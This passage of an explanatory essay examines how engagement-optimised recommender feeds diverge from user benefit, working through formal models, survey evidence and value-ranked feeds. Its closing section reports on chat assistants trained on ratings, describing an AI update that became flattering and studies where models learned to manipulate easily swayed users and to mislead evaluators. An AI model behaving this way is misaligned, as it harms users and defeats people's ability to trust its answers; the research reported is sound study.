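If they keep going in the second direction and reach p = 0.92, she would watch 11.5 unwanted items and end up 1.5 worse off than if she had never opened the app, so she stops opening it. The platform's engagement climbs steadily and then falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a heavy user who suddenly announces that she is deleting her account.

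They prove that whenever the platform can change only p, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero benefit. As long as she still benefits, raising p slightly lengthens her sessions without driving her away, so a platform that maximises engagement keeps raising p until no benefit remains. In the example, that happens at p = 10/11.

### When engagement and benefit rise together, then part

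Changing p alone is artificial, because videos that are hard to stop watching are often more enjoyable too. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore let an item's value rise along with p. The table compares the two cases, still with q = 0.9 and time worth 1. In the last column, an item's value rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises towards 1.

| Chance the impulsive self carries on (p) | Items per session | Benefit if items are always worth 2 | Benefit if items are worth 2 + p |
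|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.68 | 12 | 8 | 14.7 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 29 | She quits | 0.5 |
| 0.96 | 0 | She quits | She quits |

In the mixed case, making the feed more compulsive benefits the user at first. Her benefit peaks when sessions last about 12 items, but the platform can't identify that peak from session lengths alone. A platform that maximises engagement will continue until sessions reach about 29 items and almost none of the benefit is left. The paper's second result is that the engagement-maximising feed gives her zero benefit in this case, even though some compulsiveness would have helped her.

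Engagement can also mislead a platform even when users have no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point in the paper, and Raghavan's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute illustrates it with someone looking for a tutorial. With invented numbers, suppose clear videos are worth 8 each, the time to watch any video is worth 1 to her, and she needs two clear videos on average. Her net benefit is 2 × (8 − 1) = 14. If the platform shows her muddled videos worth 2 each and she needs ten, her net benefit is 10 × (2 − 1) = 10, but her session is five times as long. Bing's users likewise searched more when they got worse results.

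Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging feed differs from the best one only if it has a higher p or items that are worth less but hold the reflective self for longer.

The model also shows that maximising engagement is fairly safe when no item is very compulsive and all are worth about the same to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a feed of such items to salad and a compulsive one to junk food. If p never exceeds 0.1, average value stays between 1.95 and 2.05, and the best possible feed holds the user for 20 items, then maximising engagement reduces her benefit of roughly 20 by at most about 2.2. Most of the 2.2 comes from the small differences in value, which add up over every item.

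### Data that would tell the feeds apart

Platforms can't tell which kind of feed they have from average session length alone. Survey answers are too scarce to replace engagement data, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether engagement data can be trusted. If changes that lengthen sessions also raise people's satisfaction, the platform can keep maximizing engagement. If satisfaction falls, it should rely on engagement less.

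The platform can also check whether people are more satisfied after long sessions than after short ones. In the better of the two 20-item feeds, a user gains 1 from a one-item session and 20 from a twenty-item session. In the compulsive feed, the paper's formula gives 1 after one item and about 0.3 after twenty. If satisfaction rises with session length for a while and then falls, the items are probably both valuable and compulsive.

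Another option is to ask people how long they wanted to stay, much as Allcott and colleagues asked about ideal phone use. Users of the better feed would say 20 items, and users of the compulsive feed would say 10. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the gap between actual and wanted use, since an app that nobody opens has no unwanted use. In the last column of the table, the best feed for the user keeps her about two items longer than she wants.

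A platform can get some evidence of whether a feed benefits users, without surveying them, by counting how many people visit. Suppose another user's time is worth 1.2 per item. She would gain 16 per visit from the better feed but lose 4 from the compulsive one, so she would use only the better feed. Longer sessions among fewer users are therefore a warning sign, which a platform would miss if it measured only the people who visited.

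Visits fell when Facebook demoted posts that users called bad for the world. If the reflective self decides when to open the app, that drop would suggest that people had valued those posts. But in the studies of single sessions, people often opened social media out of habit or with no specific goal, and they valued those visits least.

Design changes offer a further test. In the model, a suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to take over. Users who still want more will ignore it, but those who had already had enough will leave, so a break that ends many sessions suggests a high p. Autoplay makes the reflective self less likely to take over. If it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more compulsive. However, the platform has to assume that breaks and autoplay have these effects, because the data alone cannot establish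 it.

The number of suggestions on the screen matters too. If each thumbnail has an independent 10 percent chance of tempting the impulsive self, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10 percent with one thumbnail and about 65 percent with ten. More suggestions also give the reflective self better options, so the best number for the user is not always small. In the simulations, the number that maximized engagement tended to be higher than the number best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct an example where it was lower.

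### What the model leaves out

The user's benefit from the compulsive feed is zero only if her impulsive self's enjoyment gets no weight. Counting pleasure worth 0.5 from each of the ten unwanted videos would raise her benefit to 5. People in the smartwatch study often called a session meaningless without regretting it, so giving that enjoyment some weight seems reasonable. The economists' model of temptation also gives priority to the earlier judgement, so the same objection applies to it.

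The model also keeps the user's benefit from falling below zero only by assuming that her reflective self predicts her behaviour correctly. If p is 0.92 but she believes it is 0.8, she expects a benefit of 6, gets −1.5, and keeps coming back until she corrects her belief. Participants in the 2020 experiment foresaw most but not all of their temptation, so real users could do somewhat worse than the model implies.

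The model also treats W, the value of her time elsewhere, as fixed. In a product market trap, other people's use of the app makes staying away worse, which lowers W and keeps her visiting. The number of users would then be a poor measure of how much the app benefits them.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that each item is independent of the last and that the feed does not adapt during a visit. They also leave out habit, which they suggest for future work. Habit could make the harm from a compulsive feed build up over weeks, in which case a short experiment would understate it. Their results do hold in a version of the model where each item is worth a little less than the one before. The user's benefit behaves much as before, but session length rises and falls several times as p increases, because she plans shorter visits.

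Psychologists may object to the two selves. Ahmed and colleagues report that recent neuroscience most strongly supports a different account, in which people make a single calculation in the moment that weighs the expected reward, the effort and what they are giving up. Kleinberg and colleagues say the two selves are a convenient description and that their model does not depend on the psychology. But the difference could matter for predictions, because the impulsive self in their model completely ignores the value of the user's time, whereas on the single-calculation account, someone with an exam in the morning should find it easier to stop.

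### When users choose well and the feed still fails them

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, reach a similar conclusion about engagement using a model in which users have no self-control problems. A user repeatedly chooses between the best item the platform recommends and doing something else. Most users prefer popular items and a minority prefer niche ones, and the platform doesn't initially know which kind a user prefers.

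Suppose most users like football clips and a few would much rather watch chess. The chess fans will still watch football if it is slightly better than switching off, and this looks the same in engagement data as watching something they love. A platform that shows only football therefore keeps nearly everyone watching and never discovers the chess fans. Besbes and colleagues prove that always recommending popular items maximises engagement in their model.

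The proposed remedy is for the platform, which can recommend several items at once, to include a few niche ones at the start, see who picks them, and adjust later recommendations. If the platform gives enough weight to the future, this comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and users' benefit. The example is a reason not to blame every gap between engagement and endorsement on weak willpower, because a time limit would not help the chess fans.

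Even a platform that knew what users value would have to consider what they will choose. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, distinguish an item's lasting value from its immediate appeal, and point out that recommending the most valuable items fails if nobody picks them. One of the three ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it four months later, unwatched. In their simulations, users did best when the platform took into account each item's value, the chance that they would choose it, and what they would otherwise be doing. For example, the best recommendation for a student who should be revising may be one dull enough that she goes back to studying.

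### What it costs users to steer a feed

If the platform learns from behaviour, users could try to teach it what they want by changing how they behave. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead they would have to think. This model also has two selves, but the reflective one decides whether to engage with each recommendation and the impulsive one decides how long to stay. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers what kind of user she is from the recommendations she accepts and refuses.

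Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while she works, on a service that would rather play her a favourite singer, whose songs distract her but keep her listening longer. In an illustration with invented numbers, a calm song is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's is worth 8. If she accepts the singer, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but the service learns her tastes and gives her 10 from then on. By refusing, she loses 8 once and gains 2 on each later song, so she breaks even after four more songs. She is better off refusing only if she is looking more than five songs ahead, counting the present one. In general, this threshold is the value of the better item divided by the difference between the two values, here 10 ÷ (10 − 8) = 5.

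A listener who thinks less far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the service keeps playing what suits its own goal. The closer the two items are in value, the further ahead she has to look. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, she would have to look 20 songs ahead, though giving in would also lose her only 0.5 per song.

What she gives up also depends on other listeners' tastes. If enough of them want calm music, the service will offer it from the start and she gives up nothing. The burden falls on people, like the chess fans, whose tastes differ from those of the users who dominate the data.

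A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 1 and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. The service can identify her from the click, so she no longer has to refuse the song and can accept it up to half the time. This gives her about 4 − 1 = 3 now instead of 0, and the horizon falls from 5 songs to 3.5. The nuisance is part of what makes the click informative, since someone who liked the singer would have no reason to put up with it.

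Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of their behavior. Neither assumption is safe for X. Users in the study of personal values underestimated how much the feed's priorities differed from their own, and some may have steered it the wrong way by replying to posts they disliked.

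## What the findings imply for training on behaviour

Users who change their behaviour to steer a feed get worse recommendations as a result, so platforms might do better to train on something other than engagement. No single replacement would be enough, because users may regret reading a post, spend too long on an app in an evening, or wish that nobody had the app. These problems appear differently in the data, and a signal that detects one can miss the others completely. The table shows the most that each kind of evidence could detect.

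| Evidence | Posts the user does not value | Staying longer than planned | A product market trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, replies, watch time | Rarely, because an angry reply looks like interest | No, because overstaying raises them | No |
| Return visits over weeks | Partly, if people tire of a bad feed | Partly, but habit also brings people back | No, because the trap brings people back |
| Ratings of single posts | Yes | Rarely, because every post can be good and the evening still too long | No |
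| Ratings of whole sessions | Partly | Yes | No |
| Limits set in advance | No | Yes, if people foresee the problem | No |
| A choice about everyone's use | No | No | Yes |

### Return visits

Designers who distrust clicks often propose using return visits instead. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), researchers at Meta, argue in *System-2 Recommenders* that clickbait can hold someone's attention for an evening, but over months people come back to what is worth their time.

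In their model, each visit raises the chance of further visits for a while, through two effects. One comes from impulse and fades fast. The other comes from the value the user got, and it fades slowly:

visit rate = baseline + sum over past visits of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here s is the time since a past visit, each α is the total number of extra visits that effect produces, and each β is how fast it fades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both effects produce half an extra visit, but impulse fades at a rate of 2 a day and value at 0.1 a day. After the first day, impulse will produce another 0.5 × e^(−2) = 0.07 of a visit and value another 0.5 × e^(−0.1) = 0.45, so later returns come mostly from value. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, a platform could separate the two effects using only records of visits and what people saw. On synthetic data, ranking by the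 estimated value served users much better than ranking by engagement.

The separation works only if the effects that fade slowly reflect value, but habit also fades slowly. In the 2020 experiment, use stayed lower after the payments that reduced it had ended, and on those figures the effect of past use takes about five weeks to halve. This kind of model would count that effect as value, whether or not the person was glad to have the habit. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive use or how one user's visits depend on another's.

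Users also sometimes return to a platform without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a video embedded in another site or app reaches people who never chose to open the platform it came from.

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender for podcasts, albums and playlists that is designed to build habits. It predicts "60-day return days", the number of days in the next 60 on which a listener will come back to an item. Its designers, Maystre and colleagues, hypothesise that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping people form listening habits. Repeated tests showed more engagement with the app.

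The Americans whom Allcott and colleagues surveyed wanted to spend slightly more time on music and podcasts but less on Facebook. A target of 60-day returns may well suit a podcast service, but it could harm the users of a social network, and engineers could not tell from the return data which effect it was having.

Return visits are still a better signal than clicks. They eventually revealed the damage when Bing gave people worse search results and when Facebook relaxed its safeguards against clickbait. They work best for detecting problems with a product that people are free to drop and have no strong habit of using.

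### A trap leaves no mark on one person's record

A student in a product market trap uses an app every day because being off it while her peers are on it would be worse, even if she would prefer that nobody used it. Her usage record would look the same if she loved the app, since in both cases using it is better for her than quitting alone.

In the notation used for the campus experiment, a person uses the app whenever u(1, X) is greater than u(0, X), where X is the share of other people using it. Suppose other people's use changes her well-being by some amount c whether or not she joins them. She then compares u(1, X) + c with u(0, X) + c. The c cancels, so its size doesn't affect her choice, though it may determine whether she is better off in a world with the app.

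The TikTok averages show how much this can hide. With everyone else on the app, using it was worth −$24 and abstaining −$79. Add $63 to both and they become $39 and −$16. Using the app is still worth $55 more than abstaining, so she behaves exactly as before, but she is no longer in a trap. Watching her for longer would not distinguish the two cases, even if her friends came and went, because c cancels at every value of X.

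The students wanted roughly as much money to give up maps apps on their own as to leave TikTok or Instagram. No one could have inferred from these amounts that they would pay to have everyone lose TikTok but would want money if everyone lost maps.

To find a trap, researchers need people to choose between situations that differ in what everyone does. The campus vote was one such choice, and a family's decision between two similar schools, one of which bans phones, would be another. Platforms seldom observe such choices and have little reason to offer them. A feed that every user rated more highly could make the trap worse if it drew in more people and left those who stayed off the platform worse off.

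### Predicted survey answers

The obvious way to reduce unwanted posts is to ask users what they want to see. Companies have surveyed users for years and trained models to predict the missing answers, but Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by predicted answers to questions about single posts improves retention. Several platforms had told them that at least one such model correlated with retention, depending on the question's wording and how the platform defined retention.

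Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers of short videos how well a video matches their interests. Meta had been inferring interests with simple rules, and viewers agreed with only 48.3 percent of the matches those rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers raised that to 63.2 percent. It also found 66.1 percent of the videos viewers considered matches, up from 45.4 percent. In a test on more than 10 million users, ranking partly by the model's predictions increased high survey ratings by 5.4 percent, cut low ones by 6.8 percent and raised total engagement by 5.2 percent.

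Ranking by what people say can bring a company enough benefit to justify it, at least over the length of the company's test. But more than a third of the videos the new model picks out still don't match the user's interests. Users' answers are so sparse that the model relies on the main ranking system's predictions of engagement, with some added information about the user and the video. If two videos look alike on all of those, the model will score them alike, however differently viewers feel about them. Matching someone's interests is also a modest standard, because people can be intensely interested in things they wouldn't endorse looking at, such as an ex-partner's holiday photographs.

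The choice of question matters at least as much as the number of answers. *Retentive Relevance*, another Meta paper, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions on a video feed in 18 countries, with between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each. The questions asked whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers favour the last because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. In a 14-day test, ranking with it improved retention, engagement and content quality.

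The question is a seriously flawed measure of endorsement because it measures what people expect to do. Someone who knows they can't resist videos of strangers arguing in car parks would truthfully answer "very likely", even if they wish they could. The 2020 participants forecast their own use quite accurately while wishing it were lower. If a company selects survey questions by how well they forecast behaviour, it can no longer use the survey to check whether users endorse that behaviour.

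Bakhshi and colleagues also report that answers about intention to return had an average correlation with "worth your time" of 0.69 for videos about motivation, learning and do-it-yourself, but 0.51 for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion. The researchers interpret this as a sign that their question adapts to the content. It could also mean that people come back for some celebrity videos that they do not think are worth their time.

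Questions about whole sessions could catch overstaying, which questions about single videos mostly miss. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some platforms ask about the last session at the start of the next one. This gives people time to reflect, but it excludes anyone whose last session was so bad that they never came back.

### Choices made in advance

People set time limits and break reminders when they are not scrolling, so these settings are better evidence of what they endorse than clicks are. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people adopt such settings. If more users add breaks to their feeds as the platform optimises for engagement, the extra engagement is probably making them worse off.

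The number of users who set time limits is useful as a warning sign but would be dangerous as a target. A team rewarded for reducing it could succeed by making the menu hard to find. Few people use these tools, and a limit gives the platform no information about which posts to show in the remaining time.

Saig and Rosenfeld note in *Learning to Take a Break* that users must also set up break prompts by hand and may do it badly. They propose a system that learns when to prompt each person. This saves users the effort, but the system schedules breaks to optimise long-term engagement, not to carry out a decision the user has made. It would interrupt people when that makes them more likely to keep using the service over the long run, which may not be when they want to stop.

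A lighter version would ask people, as they open the app, how long they mean to stay. Judging by the smartwatch study, comparing their answer with the actual length of the visit would predict regret better than length alone. But even one tap per visit is a nuisance, and people start many of the visits they regret most without any intention they could report.

### Feeds ranked by values the user sets

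Users could also tell the platform what they value and have it rank posts accordingly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a feed for X. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system added up the weighted scores. If someone sets caring to 1, novelty to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post that scores 4 on caring and 3 on novelty gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

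In the first experiment, 141 Americans saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, both drawn from their own For You posts. One kept X's order and the other ranked posts by a value the person held strongly. Participants correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 90 percent for caring but 47 percent for avoiding upsetting others.

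In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider later recognised their own feed 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who changed several. People with more sliders did not report significantly more effort, but some with all 19 sliders found the choice overwhelming, and some with fewer complained that they couldn't express what they wanted.

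These results show that the controls have an effect people can see. The researchers measured recognition and effort, and nobody used the feed for even a week, so the results don't show whether anyone liked it better. The posts also came from X's selection, so engagement had already determined which ones were available. A post that contradicts a value scores 0 on it, the same as an unrelated post. Someone who turns up "caring" therefore sees more kindness near the top, but the setting treats a cruel post the same as a recipe.

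A harder problem is that people may describe themselves flatteringly. In X's own ranking, the most prominent values were pleasure and novelty. Among the 47 people free to move every slider, the new feeds raised values concerned with other people's welfare far more than those concerned with personal success. X may have been showing these users too little of what they cared about, or they may have used sliders with labels like "equality" to build a feed for the person they would like to be. Their settings matched their answers on a values questionnaire to some extent (an average correlation of 0.39), but both are self-descriptions, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

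Another weakness of people who choose posts directly is that they like to be agreed with, as Milli and colleagues found when they rebuilt feeds from users' answers.

### Reading the state of mind behind a click

Researchers would like to infer what people were thinking from their behaviour, because behavioural data is plentiful and survey answers are scarce. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, compare this to sonar, which relies on physics to convert an echo's delay into a distance. They argue that psychology should play the same role for clicks, and that more data will not remove the need for a theory, because it improves predictions of behaviour without revealing what the person was thinking.

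The main example is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, the news feed ranked posts from a user's friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for the user's interest in the content. In India, it ranked posts from Hindu users' Muslim friends lower. When asked, people valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The tool that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, showed no such pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

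This suggests giving less weight to behaviour that people produce in a hurry. But doing so requires a theory of which behaviour is automatic and which is considered, and that theory can be wrong. Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by users' stated preferences increased, rather than reduced, the share of posts from their own political side. People may favour their own party on reflection as well as on impulse.

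Kleinberg et al. also acknowledge that in regular, familiar situations, automatic reactions are sometimes better than deliberate ones, even substantially better. A long-time user who flicks past a certain account without thinking may be applying years of experience with it. Researchers can test a theory of what clicks show only against a separate measure of what people think, which is why Lerman wants them to record behaviour, preferences and values separately. Inference from behaviour can therefore supplement a few survey answers but can't replace them.

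### What behaviour has going for it

All these alternatives are weak enough that a platform could reasonably keep engagement as its main signal. People's stated wishes include films they will never watch. Clicks require no extra effort from users, cover nearly every post and are hard to embellish. Engagement also often tracks value. Meta's survey ratings and engagement rose together, satisfied Kuaishou viewers had engaged more, and people on X mostly liked and reposted things that expressed their own values.

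The worst results came when platforms maximised engagement, which is different from learning from it. In one worked case in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, by Besbes and colleagues, a platform that cares about the future gives up 0.12 percent of its engagement by trying out niche items, and users' benefit rises by 53 percent. The platform still learns only from people's choices, but it offers them choices that a system maximising engagement would have withheld. A platform that cares only about the present loses 10.6 percent of its engagement under the same policy, so much of the conflict between engagement and users' benefit comes from ignoring the future.

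The figures come from a model with two kinds of content and users who choose well, and real platforms will have to give up more to make the same trade. For people who stay on longer than they want to, more varied recommendations might do nothing or make the problem worse.

### By what right does reflection win?

Any attempt to correct engagement lets one of a person's judgements overrule another. Kleinberg and colleagues favour the forward-looking judgement, but a reader could fairly ask why it should override the person's enjoyment while watching the videos.

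The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, and that an addict who takes a drug while wishing he were not moved to take it is acting on a desire he does not identify with. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so being about another desire does not explain its authority. Snobbish parents, for example, may be the reason someone wishes she preferred documentaries.

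A better reason lies in how people treat their own rules when tempted. In the 2020 experiment, many participants snoozed their time limits, so they could clearly act on what they wanted in the moment, but very few switched the limits off for good. Inertia may explain part of that, but people mostly seem to have broken the rule without wanting to abolish it, as they would with a rule they accept.

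What people want on reflection can also include indulgence. Kleinberg et al. imagine someone with a weakness for Doritos who keeps a few small bags in the house because she has decided not to give them up entirely. A "smart" pantry that learns from what she eats gradually replaces them with large bags. This undoes her considered plan, which already allowed for some Doritos.

The evidence supports acting on judgements that people have expressed about their own use, but not on a designer's guess about what they would say if they thought harder. When researchers hid toxic posts from people who had not asked for that, the participants' anxiety and depression got worse. But a designer who refuses to judge is not neutral either, because ranking by clicks also favours one of the user's judgements, and the designer's system selected the posts the user saw.

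Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe a dilemma for behavioural economics. Respecting whatever people choose leaves their mistakes alone, while correcting those mistakes with nudges requires the nudger to assume what is good for everyone. They propose algorithms that act as "thought partners" and help each person get closer to what she would want on reflection. This avoids a single standard for everyone, but the algorithm then influences the reflection it is supposed to serve. That influence is riskier because companies train their conversational systems partly on how much people like the answers.

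### Chat assistants trained on ratings

Developers of chat assistants commonly ask people to rate or compare answers, train a model to predict those judgements, and then train the assistant to give answers that the model scores highly. The assistant is therefore trained to get high predicted ratings, much as a feed can be ranked by predicted survey answers.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished because the assistant had become excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that such feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It also said that several changes had each looked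 beneficial but together had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish how much the thumbs ratings contributed, so the episode is suggestive at most. Experiments have since tested whether people prefer assistants that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant. Participants whose assistant took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that assistant more and were more willing to use it again. In *Sycophantic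 AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people talked with chatbots, mostly about politics. People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and regarded them as unbiased, but came away with more extreme views and more certain of them.

Whether these people were worse served depends partly on whether the researchers are right that apologies and moderate opinions are good for them. Some participants may have been right about the quarrel. But the researchers had set the assistants up to agree, so the assistants' approval was no evidence of who was right, and people valued it anyway.

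A thumbs-up is closer to a survey answer than to a click, because the person has stopped to give an opinion. Even so, replacing clicks with ratings does not remove the gap between what pleases people and what they would endorse, which also appears in social media feeds.

Unlike a feed, which can promote only what somebody has posted, an assistant can compose flattery to fit the person it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users, as few as 2 percent of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. Real users may be harder to tell apart, but such manipulation would hardly show in average ratings.

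Much of the evidence about social media overuse does not apply to AI assistants. People regret social media most when they open it with no goal, and they usually go to an assistant with a question or a task. Assistants used for company may be more like feeds in this respect.

The largest difference from social media is that an assistant's answer can be wrong without the user noticing. A user knows best whether she was glad to see a post, but she may be a poor judge of a contract or a diagnosis. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on human feedback made a model better at persuading evaluators that its answers were correct without making it correct more often. More reflection will not help if the user lacks the knowledge to spot the error. However, developers can check some answers without asking her, by running the code or consulting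 an expert, though they have no such test for whether a joke was worth her time.

Waiting before asking for a rating would help with some failures. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and looked for those that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users rated such conversations more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average where users appeared to have acted on the assistant's value judgements or its plans for them, which is consistent with regret, but stayed high where users had adopted false beliefs.
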